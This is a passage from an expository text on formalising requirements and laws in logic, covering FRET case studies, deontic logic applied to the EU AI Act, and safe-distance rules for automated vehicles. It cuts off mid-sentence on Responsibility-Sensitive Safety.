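A specification C refines a specification A if A permits every trace that C permits, that is, if C ⊢ A. "Immediately" refines "within 2 seconds", which refines "eventually", since a robot that stops at once also stops within two seconds. The reverse doesn't hold, as second 9 in the log shows.

Adding detail to a requirement doesn't always refine it. Making the response stricter does, but narrowing the condition that triggers the response weakens the requirement. If the managers changed *near* from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, the requirement would apply less often, and the robot could drive past somebody at 1.2 metres, which the original forbade.

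The two specifications may also use different words. If A contains an undefined predicate *too close* and C mentions only metres, neither entails the other until somebody connects them with a statement such as "*too close* is true exactly when the distance is below 1.5 metres". Computer scientists call this statement an abstraction invariant. If I is the invariant, we must then prove C, I ⊢ A. A theorem prover can check the proof, but it can't check whether 1.5 metres is a good definition of "too close", so the managers have to accept responsibility for I.

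### The aircraft engine controller

In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues used FRET on the software that controls a civilian jet engine. An aerospace company supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 outline test cases. The first requirement begins "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied".

The researchers began by turning each vague phrase into a predicate:

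if (sensorfaults & trackingPilotCommands) Controller shall satisfy controlObjectives

This is no more precise than the English, but it lists what still needs a definition. The team called such sentences parent requirements and worked out the details in child requirements, using the test cases and monthly meetings with the company over ten months. A sensor fault turned out to mean a reading that is missing or too far from its nominal value:

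sensorfaults ↔ (reading > nominal + R) ∨ (reading < nominal − R) ∨ (reading missing)

This is an abstraction invariant. The English requirement listed three examples of control objectives after an "e.g.": how long the engine takes to settle, how far it overshoots its target, and how large an error remains. The company said these were the only three that mattered here, so the requirement has three child requirements, one for each objective.

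The 14 parents and their 28 children made 42 requirements, and FRETISH could express all of them. But the permitted deviation R and the longest allowed settling time are still symbols without values. FRETISH has no way to write "for every sensor", so the team used a parameter S, understood to stand for all of them. No requirement contains an explicit time in seconds. The children use "until". The parents have no timing at all, which FRET treats as "eventually", so no delay, however long, would breach them.

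One of the published child requirements also shows that formal notation doesn't prevent mistakes. Its condition joins the three sensor cases with "or", then adds the pilot's command with "and", without brackets around the sensor cases. By the usual convention, "and" is applied before "or", so the pilot's command matters only if the sensor reading is missing. The parent requirement applies only while the controller is tracking pilot commands, so the team presumably meant something else. xAI's clause about weapons and critical infrastructure has the same kind of ambiguity, but in formal notation the convention determines the interpretation without any warning.

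FRET lets users label one requirement as another's parent but doesn't check how the two are related. Farrell and colleagues thought the links in this set looked like refinement, and left the proofs for later. The proofs may need extra assumptions, because the children of the first requirement apply only when the gap between a reference value and the sensor's value exceeds a threshold. A trace with a sensor fault and a smaller gap could therefore satisfy every child and still violate the parent.

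Later work gave mixed results. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), a review of four FRET projects, reports that the team expressed 121 of 142 requirements for a mechanical lung ventilator. Some of the links between parent and child requirements did not fit the definition of refinement. For example, one parent described how start-up begins, but its child required that no patient be connected during start-up or a self-test, which the parent did not mention. The team also reports struggling to attach FRET's output to the engine model because the model was so large. In a project on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, programs that monitored the system revealed errors in the requirements.

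### Robot-assisted dressing

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, studied 146 requirements for a robot that helps people put on a jacket. An earlier hazard analysis had recommended a measure for each hazard, and these measures became the requirements. Part of the analysis considered mistakes the user might make at each stage of dressing. The rest considered, for each robot action, what would happen if the robot omitted it, performed it wrongly, acted too early or too late, or used a wrong value.

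Two researchers formalised the 146 source requirements over ten weeks. An expert on the dressing robot and an expert on FRET checked every result. The researchers produced 117 different FRETISH requirements, because they split some source requirements and found that others had the same meaning.

For example, the hazard "User obstructs path" came with advice to track the user's position, alert the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The researchers turned this into three requirements. One of them, to pause and remind the user to keep still if a collision threatened, had the same formal version as a requirement from another stage of dressing. The researchers counted the two as one but kept both records, so anyone who later changes the formula can see which hazards it covers.

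Identical formulas can also be a sign that part of a requirement has been lost. One source requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same sentence about stopping the feedback, which left out the duty to listen.

Most of the requirements concerned immediate reactions or the order of events: 44 used "immediately" and 38 used "before". Only ten used "within", for which somebody has to choose a number. In one of these, the source required corrective action "in a timely manner", and the formal version reads:

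Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied

In another requirement, "timely" became five ticks of the system's clock. The robot was also supposed to detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9:

P≥1 [G (potential_collision → P≥0.9 [collision_detected])]

Here P≥0.9 means that the statement in brackets has a probability of at least 90%. If the 0.9 applied to the whole requirement, including its condition, a robot that never detects a potential collision could still comply. For example, if a collision threatens in only 5% of dressing sessions, the other 95% satisfy the requirement because they contain nothing to detect. Mavridou and colleagues avoided this by placing FRET's probability field after the condition, so the robot must have at least a 90% chance of success each time a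 collision threatens.

These numbers came from the dressing expert's experience in the laboratory. The researchers spent about ten hours with the expert on unclear requirements, and they conclude that FRET can expose a missing bound but can't determine the right one. If anything, this overstates what FRET can do, since four of the 117 requirements have no timing and so default to "eventually". Once a number is written down, though, other people can challenge it. Many might object to a robot that misses one potential collision in ten, even though few would object to "a high level of accuracy".

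FRET also couldn't capture how some terms related to each other. The requirements described data as "valid", "accurate", "correct" or "safe", and the discussions showed that each word meant something slightly different. For instance, a value had to be valid and accurate before it could be correct. The researchers would like FRET to let users state such relationships once and check all the requirements against them.

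### Checking a set of requirements

A requirement that looks right on its own may clash with another. Cimatti and colleagues describe two checks on a whole set, which we can write as φ1 to φn. (They also check whether the requirements allow a given scenario.)

The requirements are logically consistent if at least one trace satisfies φ1 ∧ … ∧ φn. If the program finds such a trace, it displays it. If the requirements contradict each other, the program can produce a minimal set of conflicting requirements, where removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. This check requires no knowledge of trains or robots. It is also necessary alongside refinement, because a contradictory specification permits no traces and therefore refines every other specification.

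The other check is for entailment. An expert writes down a property ψ that ought to follow from the requirements, and the program looks for a trace that satisfies φ1 ∧ … ∧ φn ∧ ¬ψ. If no such trace exists, the requirements guarantee ψ. If one does, it shows how a system could meet every requirement and still violate ψ.

The warehouse managers might expect that once a person has been near for two seconds, the robot stands still until the person leaves. The requirement "upon near Robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy stopped" doesn't guarantee this. Seconds 0 to 8 of the log are a counterexample: the robot stops at second 4, as required, and moves off at second 5 with the person still beside it. The managers could add a second requirement:

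whenever persisted(2, near) Robot shall immediately satisfy stopped

A failed check can mean that the translator wrote the wrong formula or that the source text is flawed, and someone who knows the field has to work out which. To describe trains, Cimatti and colleagues used a language with objects, continuous speeds and time. No program can decide every question in such a language, and theirs works with a fixed number of objects and may fail to find an answer. They formalised a realistic part of the train specifications, and experts from manufacturers and railway companies gave positive feedback at a workshop and training courses. This feedback is encouraging, but a count of the faults found would be stronger evidence.

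Requirements can also be consistent but impossible to implement. For example, the warehouse robot might have to keep moving for ten seconds whenever an urgent order arrives. This is consistent with stopping for people, because a log in which nobody comes near can satisfy both requirements. But the robot doesn't control when people approach, and if a person and an urgent order arrive together, no program could meet both requirements. A set of requirements is realisable if some implementation can satisfy all of them whatever happens around it.

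FRET can check requirements for conflicts, and Chakraborty and colleagues used it on the dressing requirements. One requirement was that the robot confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk. Two others required it to use several means of communication, such as speech and gesture, before confirming a command if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. In some situations, the robot would therefore have to both confirm at once and wait. The researchers proposed a new wording but don't report whether it removed every conflict. The check also found that many requirements failed at the first moment because the robot's starting state was undefined. The solver crashed or ran out of time on some groups of requirements, and it ignored probabilities throughout.

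### Does the benefit come from the formality?

All of these studies found faults in the requirements they formalised, but Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, point out that the formal notation may not be the reason. They list five possible explanations: the precision of the new notation, the act of rewriting in any form, the skill of the people doing it, the time they spend, and the software they use. If rewriting and time explain most of the benefit, a company could get it more cheaply by having good engineers rephrase every requirement in plain English.

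The studies can't rule out that the gains came from rereading and discussing the English, because neither had a comparison group that spent the same hours rereading it. The engine team met with the company over ten months, and most of the new detail came from these conversations. The company's staff said FRET was useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning". The dressing researchers did not systematically record how many clarifications they needed or how these changed the formulas. However, rereading seems a less likely explanation for the conflict over confirming commands, which a solver found by searching through combinations of requirements. The case for automated checks is therefore somewhat stronger than the case for formal notation as such.

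Habli and Rae proposed, but did not run, an experiment to test whether formality itself helps people find faults in requirements. Participants would rewrite the same requirements and report the faults they found. The researchers would vary how formal the new version was, how much it differed from the original, and the participants' expertise, time and software. If participants found more faults with more formality, regardless of the other factors, the improvement could be attributed to formality. Habli and Rae suggested recruiting a supporter of each explanation to agree in advance that the test was fair.

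Later work suggests that the gap remains. *Requirements Quality Research* (2023) finds that the field mostly sets rules for good requirements without connecting them to what happens later in development. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) reanalyses one of the few controlled experiments on requirements quality that its authors know of, and that experiment concerned grammar rather than logic.

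There is more evidence about whether people can read the formulas, and it isn't reassuring. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of misconceptions about temporal logic, tested whether people could translate between formulas and English. *STL* (2023), short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", asked people with and without training in formal methods to judge what a system would do under a temporal-logic specification. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy for humans to interpret and that experts overestimate how easy they are. This weakens any validation that consists of showing someone a formula and asking if it looks right. A warehouse manager who approved "upon near" might well change their mind after seeing the robot set off at second 5.

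## Expressing duties, exceptions and breaches in logic

The formula G (near → F≤2 stopped) describes a robot that stops for people, but it doesn't express a duty. If the robot fails to stop, the formula is false of the log, but it doesn't specify what should happen next. Safety manuals usually add a rule for this case, such as "If the robot fails to stop, the supervisor must take it out of service." A duty still holds after it is breached, and the breach creates new duties for someone, in this case the supervisor.

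Suppose a translator writes the supervisor's duty as a second temporal formula and requires both formulas to hold. Every trace that satisfies the first formula contains no failure, so the supervisor's duty never arises. A trace with a failure violates the combined requirement whatever the supervisor does next. A program could check each formula separately, but someone would still have to specify how the two are related.

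Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that this makes norms different from other constraints. Breaking a norm puts a system in an illegal state, and a remedy can make its conduct lawful again, though less than ideal. His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three rules:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
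- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The defence excuses collecting the personal information. Collecting the medical information is still illegal, because the company never had permission to collect personal information. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, and all of them agreed.

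He then wrote the act in temporal logic, with "never" for prohibitions and "eventually" for permissions, and the company's trace satisfied every formula. Part of the third rule had become "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". This is trivially true of a company that does collect personal information.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, since "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They describe the illegal traces directly:

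F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))

This formula describes traces in which, at some point, there is no court order and the company either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. Two similar formulas describe fully compliant traces and those where the company remedied its breach. Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas.

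So temporal logic can express which traces break the act. But a person first had to read the act and work out which combinations are illegal, and Governatori had already objected that this leaves the legal reasoning to humans. That may be acceptable for checking logs against a short text. In a long text, where a permission in one clause changes a prohibition in another, it would help if the duties in force could be derived in the logic.

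### The operators of standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p ought to be the case, O(¬p) means that p is forbidden, and P(p), which is short for ¬O(¬p), means that p is permitted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains these operators with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Some worlds are acceptable by the norms in question. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. The actual world may not be acceptable, so the logic can represent a duty that still holds after someone breaches it, with O(p) and ¬p both true.

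We need two principles. First, O(p) and O(p → q) together entail O(q). Second, O(p) and O(¬p) can't both be true, because we assume that at least one world is acceptable.

The logic also can't express that a text doesn't cover a case, because everything in it is either obligatory, forbidden or optional. To record such a gap, a translator needs another operator that means "according to this text".

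### The duty to correct a breach

Providers must ensure that their high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 20, providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a system on the market does not conform "shall immediately take the necessary corrective actions" to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it (*Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*, ai-act-law.eu).

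A duty that arises from the breach of another duty is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties cause trouble in deontic logic. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, fit Article 20 to his pattern. Let c mean that the system complies and a that the provider takes corrective action. Leaving aside what the provider believes, we can write:

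1. O(c): the system ought to comply.
2. O(c → ¬a): it ought to be that if the system complies, the provider takes no corrective action.
3. ¬c → O(a): if the system does not comply, the provider ought to take corrective action.
4. ¬c: the system does not comply.

Lines 1 and 2 entail O(¬a) by the first principle, and lines 3 and 4 entail O(a). By the second principle, these can't both be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a compliance program that used these four lines could prove any statement.

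Dropping the second principle doesn't help much. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, the provider would still have a duty to act and a duty not to act, and in this family of logics one such pair of duties makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

However, line 2 isn't in Article 20. Lawniczak and Benzmüller supplied it to complete Chisholm's pattern, in the words "must not take any corrective actions". A footnote acknowledges a suggestion that "need not" might be more appropriate, and leaves the question for later. "Need not" seems the better reading, since the Act gives no reason to punish a provider for recalling a compliant system out of caution. Line 2 then becomes:

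c → ¬O(a)

O(¬a) no longer follows, so the contradiction disappears. For this article, the paradox depended on how the translator filled in something the text left unsaid.

Some texts do contain both conditional duties. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a manager who ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she doesn't, she ought not to submit it. The second instruction can't be read as saying only that she need not submit it. Even the "need not" version of Article 20 has an odd consequence. O(c) and O(a) entail O(c ∧ a), so it ought to be that the system complies and the provider corrects it anyway.

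### Conditional obligation

Dyadic deontic logic avoids these problems by building the condition into the operator. We write O(q | p) for "if p, then it ought to be that q". In an early version, this is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. To apply it to Article 20, we need to rank four kinds of world:

| Rank | System complies | Provider takes corrective action |
|---|---|---|
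| 1 (best) | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 (worst) | No | No |

In the best worlds overall, the system complies, so O(c) is true. Among worlds with a compliant system, the best have no corrective action, so O(¬a | c) is true. Among worlds with a non-compliant system, the best have corrective action, so O(a | ¬c) is true. The last two duties don't contradict each other because they have different conditions. To express "need not", we put ranks 1 and 2 on the same level, so a provider with a compliant system is free to act or not.

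A provider with a non-compliant system will want to know whether it has a plain duty to act, O(a). Two rules could be used to derive such a duty from a conditional one. Factual detachment lets us infer O(q) from p and O(q | p), and deontic detachment lets us infer O(q) from O(p) and O(q | p). If we accept both without limits, the contradiction returns under the "must not" reading.

Factual detachment also gives strange results if the condition is something a person could still avoid. Under the rule that if you kill someone, you ought to do it gently, a man who will murder his mother next week would have a duty to murder her gently. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common compromise, which allows the inference only if the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. This suits Article 20. Once a provider has sold a faulty system, it can't undo the sale, so the duty to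 correct the fault applies. While the system is still in development, the provider's duty is to make it comply.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a more elaborate logic that separates ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, the system complies and needs no correction, but as things stand, the provider ought to correct it. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action. Lawniczak and Benzmüller nevertheless chose Carmo and Jones's logic for the AI Act.

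### A formal analysis of the AI Act

To prepare for formalising the Act, Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the relevant parts several times and listed what they call modalities, the kinds of statement that a logic would have to express.

| Modality | Example from the Act | Suggested logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Correcting a non-compliant system | Dyadic deontic logic |
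| Agency | Providers, specifically, must have a quality management system | Logics of "seeing to it that" |
| Belief | "have reason to consider" | Epistemic logic |
| Time | Importers must check a system before placing it on the market | Temporal logic |
| Exceptions | "unless" | Non-monotonic logic |
| Fuzziness | "strictly necessary" | Fuzzy logic |

A single sentence often combines several of these. For example, Article 36 places a duty on the overseeing authority when an organisation that assesses AI systems "no longer" meets its requirements. The breach and the new duty belong to different parties, and the phrase "no longer" also refers to time.

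Lawniczak and Benzmüller worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). They defined the operators of each deontic logic in Isabelle/HOL's language so that its existing tools could reason with them. These tools include Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs, and Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples and for small models that show a set of formulas is consistent.

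The researchers encoded three of the prohibitions in Article 5 and two contrary-to-duty cases, one for providers and one for importers. Sledgehammer proved that an example system fell under a prohibition, and when they left out some of the facts, Nitpick found a counterexample. In the provider case, the provers derived the duty to inform an authority after a breach. Nitpick also confirmed that the absurd duty to kill everyone didn't follow from the formulas.

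These results show that the tools can reason with the formulas, but some of the formulas don't match the Act. The formula for social scoring applies only to systems used by public authorities. The article quoted beside it has no such limit, so a private company's scoring system would wrongly not be covered. The formula for subliminal techniques applies only to systems whose purpose is to distort behaviour, whereas the Act also covers systems that merely have this effect. A prover could not have found these faults, because they concern validation.

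The encoding of Article 20 also leaves out the provider's belief. The encoded duty depends on whether the system actually complies, so a provider with good reason to suspect that its system doesn't comply would have no duty to act if the system did comply. A similar problem arises when an AI developer's promise depends on what it believes about its model. Lawniczak and Benzmüller had not yet tested logics for belief, time, exceptions or fuzziness.

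Agency was difficult to formalize. The first attempt used a logic that combines time, duties and what agents bring about. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick couldn't find a model to confirm that the axioms were consistent. Nitpick looks for finite models, and in this logic the chain of worlds never ends, because every world has a later one and no world is later than itself.

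They then extended Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. One version gave each type of agent, such as providers, its own obligation operator. It handled contrary-to-duty cases, but Nitpick found no models with more than two worlds, too few for the four kinds of world in the table for Article 20. The other version used a single operator that takes the agent as an input. It was more flexible and could, for instance, give duties to a subset of providers, but it handled contrary-to-duty cases poorly and Nitpick found only models with one world.

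A more recent result casts doubt on the underlying logic. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that four of the axioms Carmo and Jones have proposed make anything that is still possible obligatory after a breach. All four are in Lawniczak and Benzmüller's published code for the version with separate operators. Let b be anything the provider of a non-compliant system could still do, such as shredding its records. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

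1. The system ought to comply, so it ought to be that the system complies or the provider shreds its records: O(c ∨ b).
2. In this logic, a duty survives under a narrower condition as long as someone can still fulfil it, which gives O(c ∨ b | ¬c).
3. If the system doesn't comply, only shredding can make "c or b" true, which gives O(b | ¬c).

By the same argument, a non-compliant provider has both a duty to recall the system and a duty to leave it on sale. The published test about killing everyone doesn't reveal this problem because it checks for an unconditional duty, O(b). The simple ranking of worlds avoids the problem because step 2 fails there. The best worlds with a non-compliant system are those with corrective action, and they need not contain any shredding. Lawniczak and Benzmüller plan to try a logic of this kind, Lennart Åqvist's system E, which already has an Isabelle/HOL version.

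### Exceptions and priorities

In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion. If a set of formulas entails that a company must not collect personal information, it still entails this after we add that the company has a court order. Adding a permission to collect the information only creates a contradiction. In non-monotonic logics, such as defeasible logic, new information can defeat a conclusion.

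A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, says what normally follows. A conclusion stands if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a rule with higher priority. Here are two rules from Governatori's privacy act:

r1: ⇒ O(¬personal)

r2: order ⇒ P(personal)

with r2 > r1, meaning that r2 has priority. Without a court order, only r1 applies, and the company must not collect personal information. With one, both rules apply, r2 wins, and the company may collect it. Medical information needs two more rules:

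r3: ⇒ O(¬medical)

r4: P(personal) ⇒ P(medical)

with r4 > r3. Now consider the company that had no court order and destroyed the personal information unread. It never had permission to collect personal information, so r4 doesn't apply and r3 stands. The medical collection was illegal, which is the answer the lawyers gave and Governatori's temporal formulas missed.

Priorities let a translator add a rule for each clause without changing the others. We could get the same results without priorities by adding "if there is no court order" to r1, and Governatori describes a procedure for doing so. But we would then have to rewrite the general rule for each new exception, and it would gradually stop resembling its source sentence. Even with priorities, the translator has to work out which rule overrides which. In the case of Anthropic's exception for lowering its safeguards, the translator would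 have to guess or ask.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes a related approach and avoids Chisholm's contradiction by writing norms as constraints that can be preempted. A translator must still distinguish exceptions from breaches. In another example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, you ought not to kill the dog Fido, but you ought to if Fido is attacking a child. The attack cancels the original duty, so whoever kills Fido has done nothing wrong. But a murderer who kills gently has still broken the rule against killing. If a translator wrote Article 20 as an exception to the duty to comply, a provider could sell a faulty system and then recall it without having broken any rule.

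Defeasible rules can also give a vague term a default meaning. Suppose a traffic rule requires drivers to keep a "safe distance". A translator might write:

r5: gap ≥ 2 seconds ⇒ safe

r6: wet ∧ gap < 3 seconds ⇒ ¬safe

with r6 > r5. A gap of 2.4 seconds is then safe on a dry road but not on a wet one. If a court later decides that heavy trailers need more room, the translator adds a rule for trailers. This makes defeasible logic a good fit for open texture, since rulings on unforeseen cases can accumulate without anyone redefining the term. Someone still has to choose the numbers, for which engineers have built models of braking and reaction times.

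Whether a court would accept these rules is a separate problem. In *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022), Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center report on formalising part of Germany's road traffic act. They identify a "congruence problem" in making a rule mean the same thing in a vehicle's software as it does in law. Defeasible rules don't solve this, but they at least let a lawyer dispute r6 without rejecting r5.

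### Degrees of necessity

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public, "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for certain objectives. According to the text quoted in Dallmeier's *New EU guidelines on prohibited AI practices under the EU AI Act*, these include searching for missing persons and preventing an imminent threat to life.

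Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest fuzzy logic for phrases of this kind. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). In one common version, "p and q" is as true as the less true of the two. Suppose "the police are looking for a missing child" has degree 1, and "the search needs facial recognition" has degree 0.7 because officers could go through the footage by hand but would lose a day. Joining the two statements with "and" then gives a statement of degree 0.7.

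The police need to know whether they may switch the system on, so someone has to set a cut-off. If the need is rated 0.7, they may switch it on with a cut-off of 0.6 but not with one of 0.9. "Strictly" suggests a high cut-off but doesn't specify a number. The 0.7 doesn't come from the Act either, and another officer might have said 0.4. Fuzzy logic can work out what follows from the degrees, but it doesn't determine who sets them or how. It may be more useful for the words "in so far as", which suggest that a weaker need justifies a more limited use, such as fewer cameras or a shorter search. Some phrases on Lawniczak and Benzmüller's list don't need degrees. For example, "at a minimum" sets a lower bound, which ordinary logic can express.

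The Act deals with the question of who decides more directly. According to *The EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, a guide by the vendor Modulos, the police need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent body. A translator can therefore leave *strictly necessary* as a judgement predicate, which the formula doesn't define and a person must decide, and write the part that a log can show:

G (recognition_on → authorised)

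An auditor could use this formula to catch police who switched the system on without asking. An appeal court would have to decide whether the judge was right to call the search strictly necessary.

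## Replacing vague terms with numerical models in road traffic rules

Some vague terms describe physical situations that an engineer can model, whereas a judge has to decide whether a use of facial recognition is "strictly necessary". Whether one car is following another at a safe distance depends on their speeds, their brakes and how quickly the driver behind reacts, so a translator can replace "safe" with a calculation. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in road traffic, where an automated vehicle has to apply such terms many times a second, without waiting for a court ruling.

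Much of the work starts from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), which turns the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into national rules. Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff formalised parts of the Convention in 2015. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), Rizaldi and Althoff then used a theorem prover to verify a definition of "safe distance". Such a proof shows that a car keeping this distance won't hit the car ahead if the assumptions about brakes and reactions hold.

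### One rule, from statute to formula

Section 4(1) of the StVO requires a driver following another vehicle to keep, "as a rule", a "sufficient distance" to "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops". In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this into a formula in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions, rewrote each rule as a precise sentence that a lawyer could check, defined predicates, and combined the predicates in metric temporal logic.

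In the rewritten rule, a vehicle must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead of it in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one of them stops suddenly. If somebody cuts in and shortens the gap, the vehicle behind has three seconds to restore it. With shorter names for the predicates, the formula is:

G (same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O≤3 (cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in) → safe_gap)

The operator O≤3 means "at some moment in the past three seconds" and P means "at the previous moment", so the inner bracket is true at the moment a cut-in starts. The whole formula means that at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the past three seconds, the gap to it must be safe.

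The predicate *safe_gap* contains the numerical model. It is true if the gap is longer than

v_r t + v_r² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, b_r and b_f are how hard each can brake, and t is the rear vehicle's reaction time. The first two terms add up to the distance that the rear vehicle needs to stop. The last term is the distance that the front vehicle covers while braking, which the rear vehicle can use as well.

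Maierhofer and colleagues set b_r to 10 m/s², b_f to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the formula then gives only 11 metres. German driving schools teach drivers to keep a distance of half the speedometer reading in metres, which would be 54 metres here. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer, and changing it to one second raises the result to 32 metres. The distance also grows quickly if the rear car is faster. For a car at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, it is 42 metres even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

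The formula omits the statute's words "as a rule", which allow for exceptions without listing them. Its only exception is for cut-ins. Defeasible logic would leave room for others.

### Checks on recorded traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) reports that a drone filmed this traffic at six sites around Cologne, so the drivers didn't know they were being recorded. Each vehicle appears in the data for several seconds and counts as violating a rule if it breaks the rule at any moment.

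| Rule | Vehicles that complied | Vehicles that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% | 37.08% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% | 22.08% |
| Don't brake without reason | 94.93% | 5.07% |
| Don't pass on the right | 99.17% | 0.83% |
| Don't impede the traffic flow | 99.79% | 0.21% |
| All of the tested rules | 36.56% | 63.44% |

Three other rules, including the duty to leave a lane free for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam, had perfect compliance only because the situations they govern never came up.

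The 37% is hard to interpret. Many motorists do drive too close, and 11 metres at 108 km/h is a lenient limit for a human driver. But a driver who comes up fast behind a lorry and pulls out to overtake a second later also violates the formula, and a court might well not object. A lawyer would have to look at a sample of the violations to separate the two cases.

The printed definition of unnecessary braking contains a mistake. It has the form "the vehicle is slowing down → it is braking abruptly without reason". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so by this definition a car at constant speed is braking unnecessarily. The translators presumably meant "and" instead of "→". Almost 95% of the vehicles passed, so the program that checked them can't have used the printed definition.

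Esterle and colleagues checked a similar set of rules on INTERACTION, a dataset of dense traffic, at one merging site in Germany and one in China. With a reaction time of one second, drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time at the German site and 4% at the Chinese one. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left an unsafe distance to the vehicle behind. These figures can't be compared directly with the 37% from highD, because most are shares of time rather than shares of vehicles. German rules also didn't apply to the drivers in China.

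The recordings also helped to validate the formulas. Esterle and colleagues point out that a violation rate close to 100% probably indicates an error in the formula, and they used the data to correct their predicates over several rounds. This works well for finding blunders, but adjusting the formulas until most drivers passed would be a mistake, since the formulas would then describe how people drive, including their common offences.

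### Where the numbers come from

Some numbers in these rules have a legal source. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the overtaken vehicle, and a German court put the minimum difference at 10 km/h. The ruling concerned lorries, but Esterle and colleagues applied it to cars because they found nothing better. They had to choose other numbers without a legal source. For example, the StVO relaxes several rules in dense traffic, but no authority has defined "dense" for automated vehicles, so the researchers settled on eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

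They also found a conflict between two rules that no number could resolve. On motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the neighbouring lane must each let one vehicle in. The StVO doesn't explicitly make the second rule an exception to the first. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes "rulebooks" that rank traffic rules, so that when a vehicle can't obey two rules at once, it breaks the less important one. A legislature would still have to approve the ranking.

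A translator can also keep some of the vagueness. The workshop proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues describe a project in which researchers, a car manufacturer and a law firm formalised 111 rules of the StVO for motorway driving. Because the rules contain vague terms, they wrote each one twice. One version is true only if the driver has certainly complied, and the other only if the driver has certainly broken the rule. If the two versions for safe distance used thresholds of 60 and 20 metres, a gap of 40 metres would satisfy neither, and a person would have to decide. Using two versions is more faithful to the law, but a car's computer still has to choose a following distance.

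Other researchers have formalised rules without setting the numbers. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, translated three rules of the UK Highway Code, including the rule that drivers at a stop sign must wait for a "safe gap" before moving off. Their formula requires the driver to stop, wait until there is a gap, and then enter. In a later paper, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022), Alves and Schwammberger define a safe gap as free space of at least a given size, but leave the size open because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. A program could use the formula to catch a driver who never stopped, but not one who pulled out into a gap that was too small.

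### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known model of a safe distance comes from industry. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a set of rules for following, merging, giving way and driving with a blocked view. The rules are meant to ensure that a vehicle that obeys them never causes a crash, though somebody else might still crash into it. The minimum following distance is

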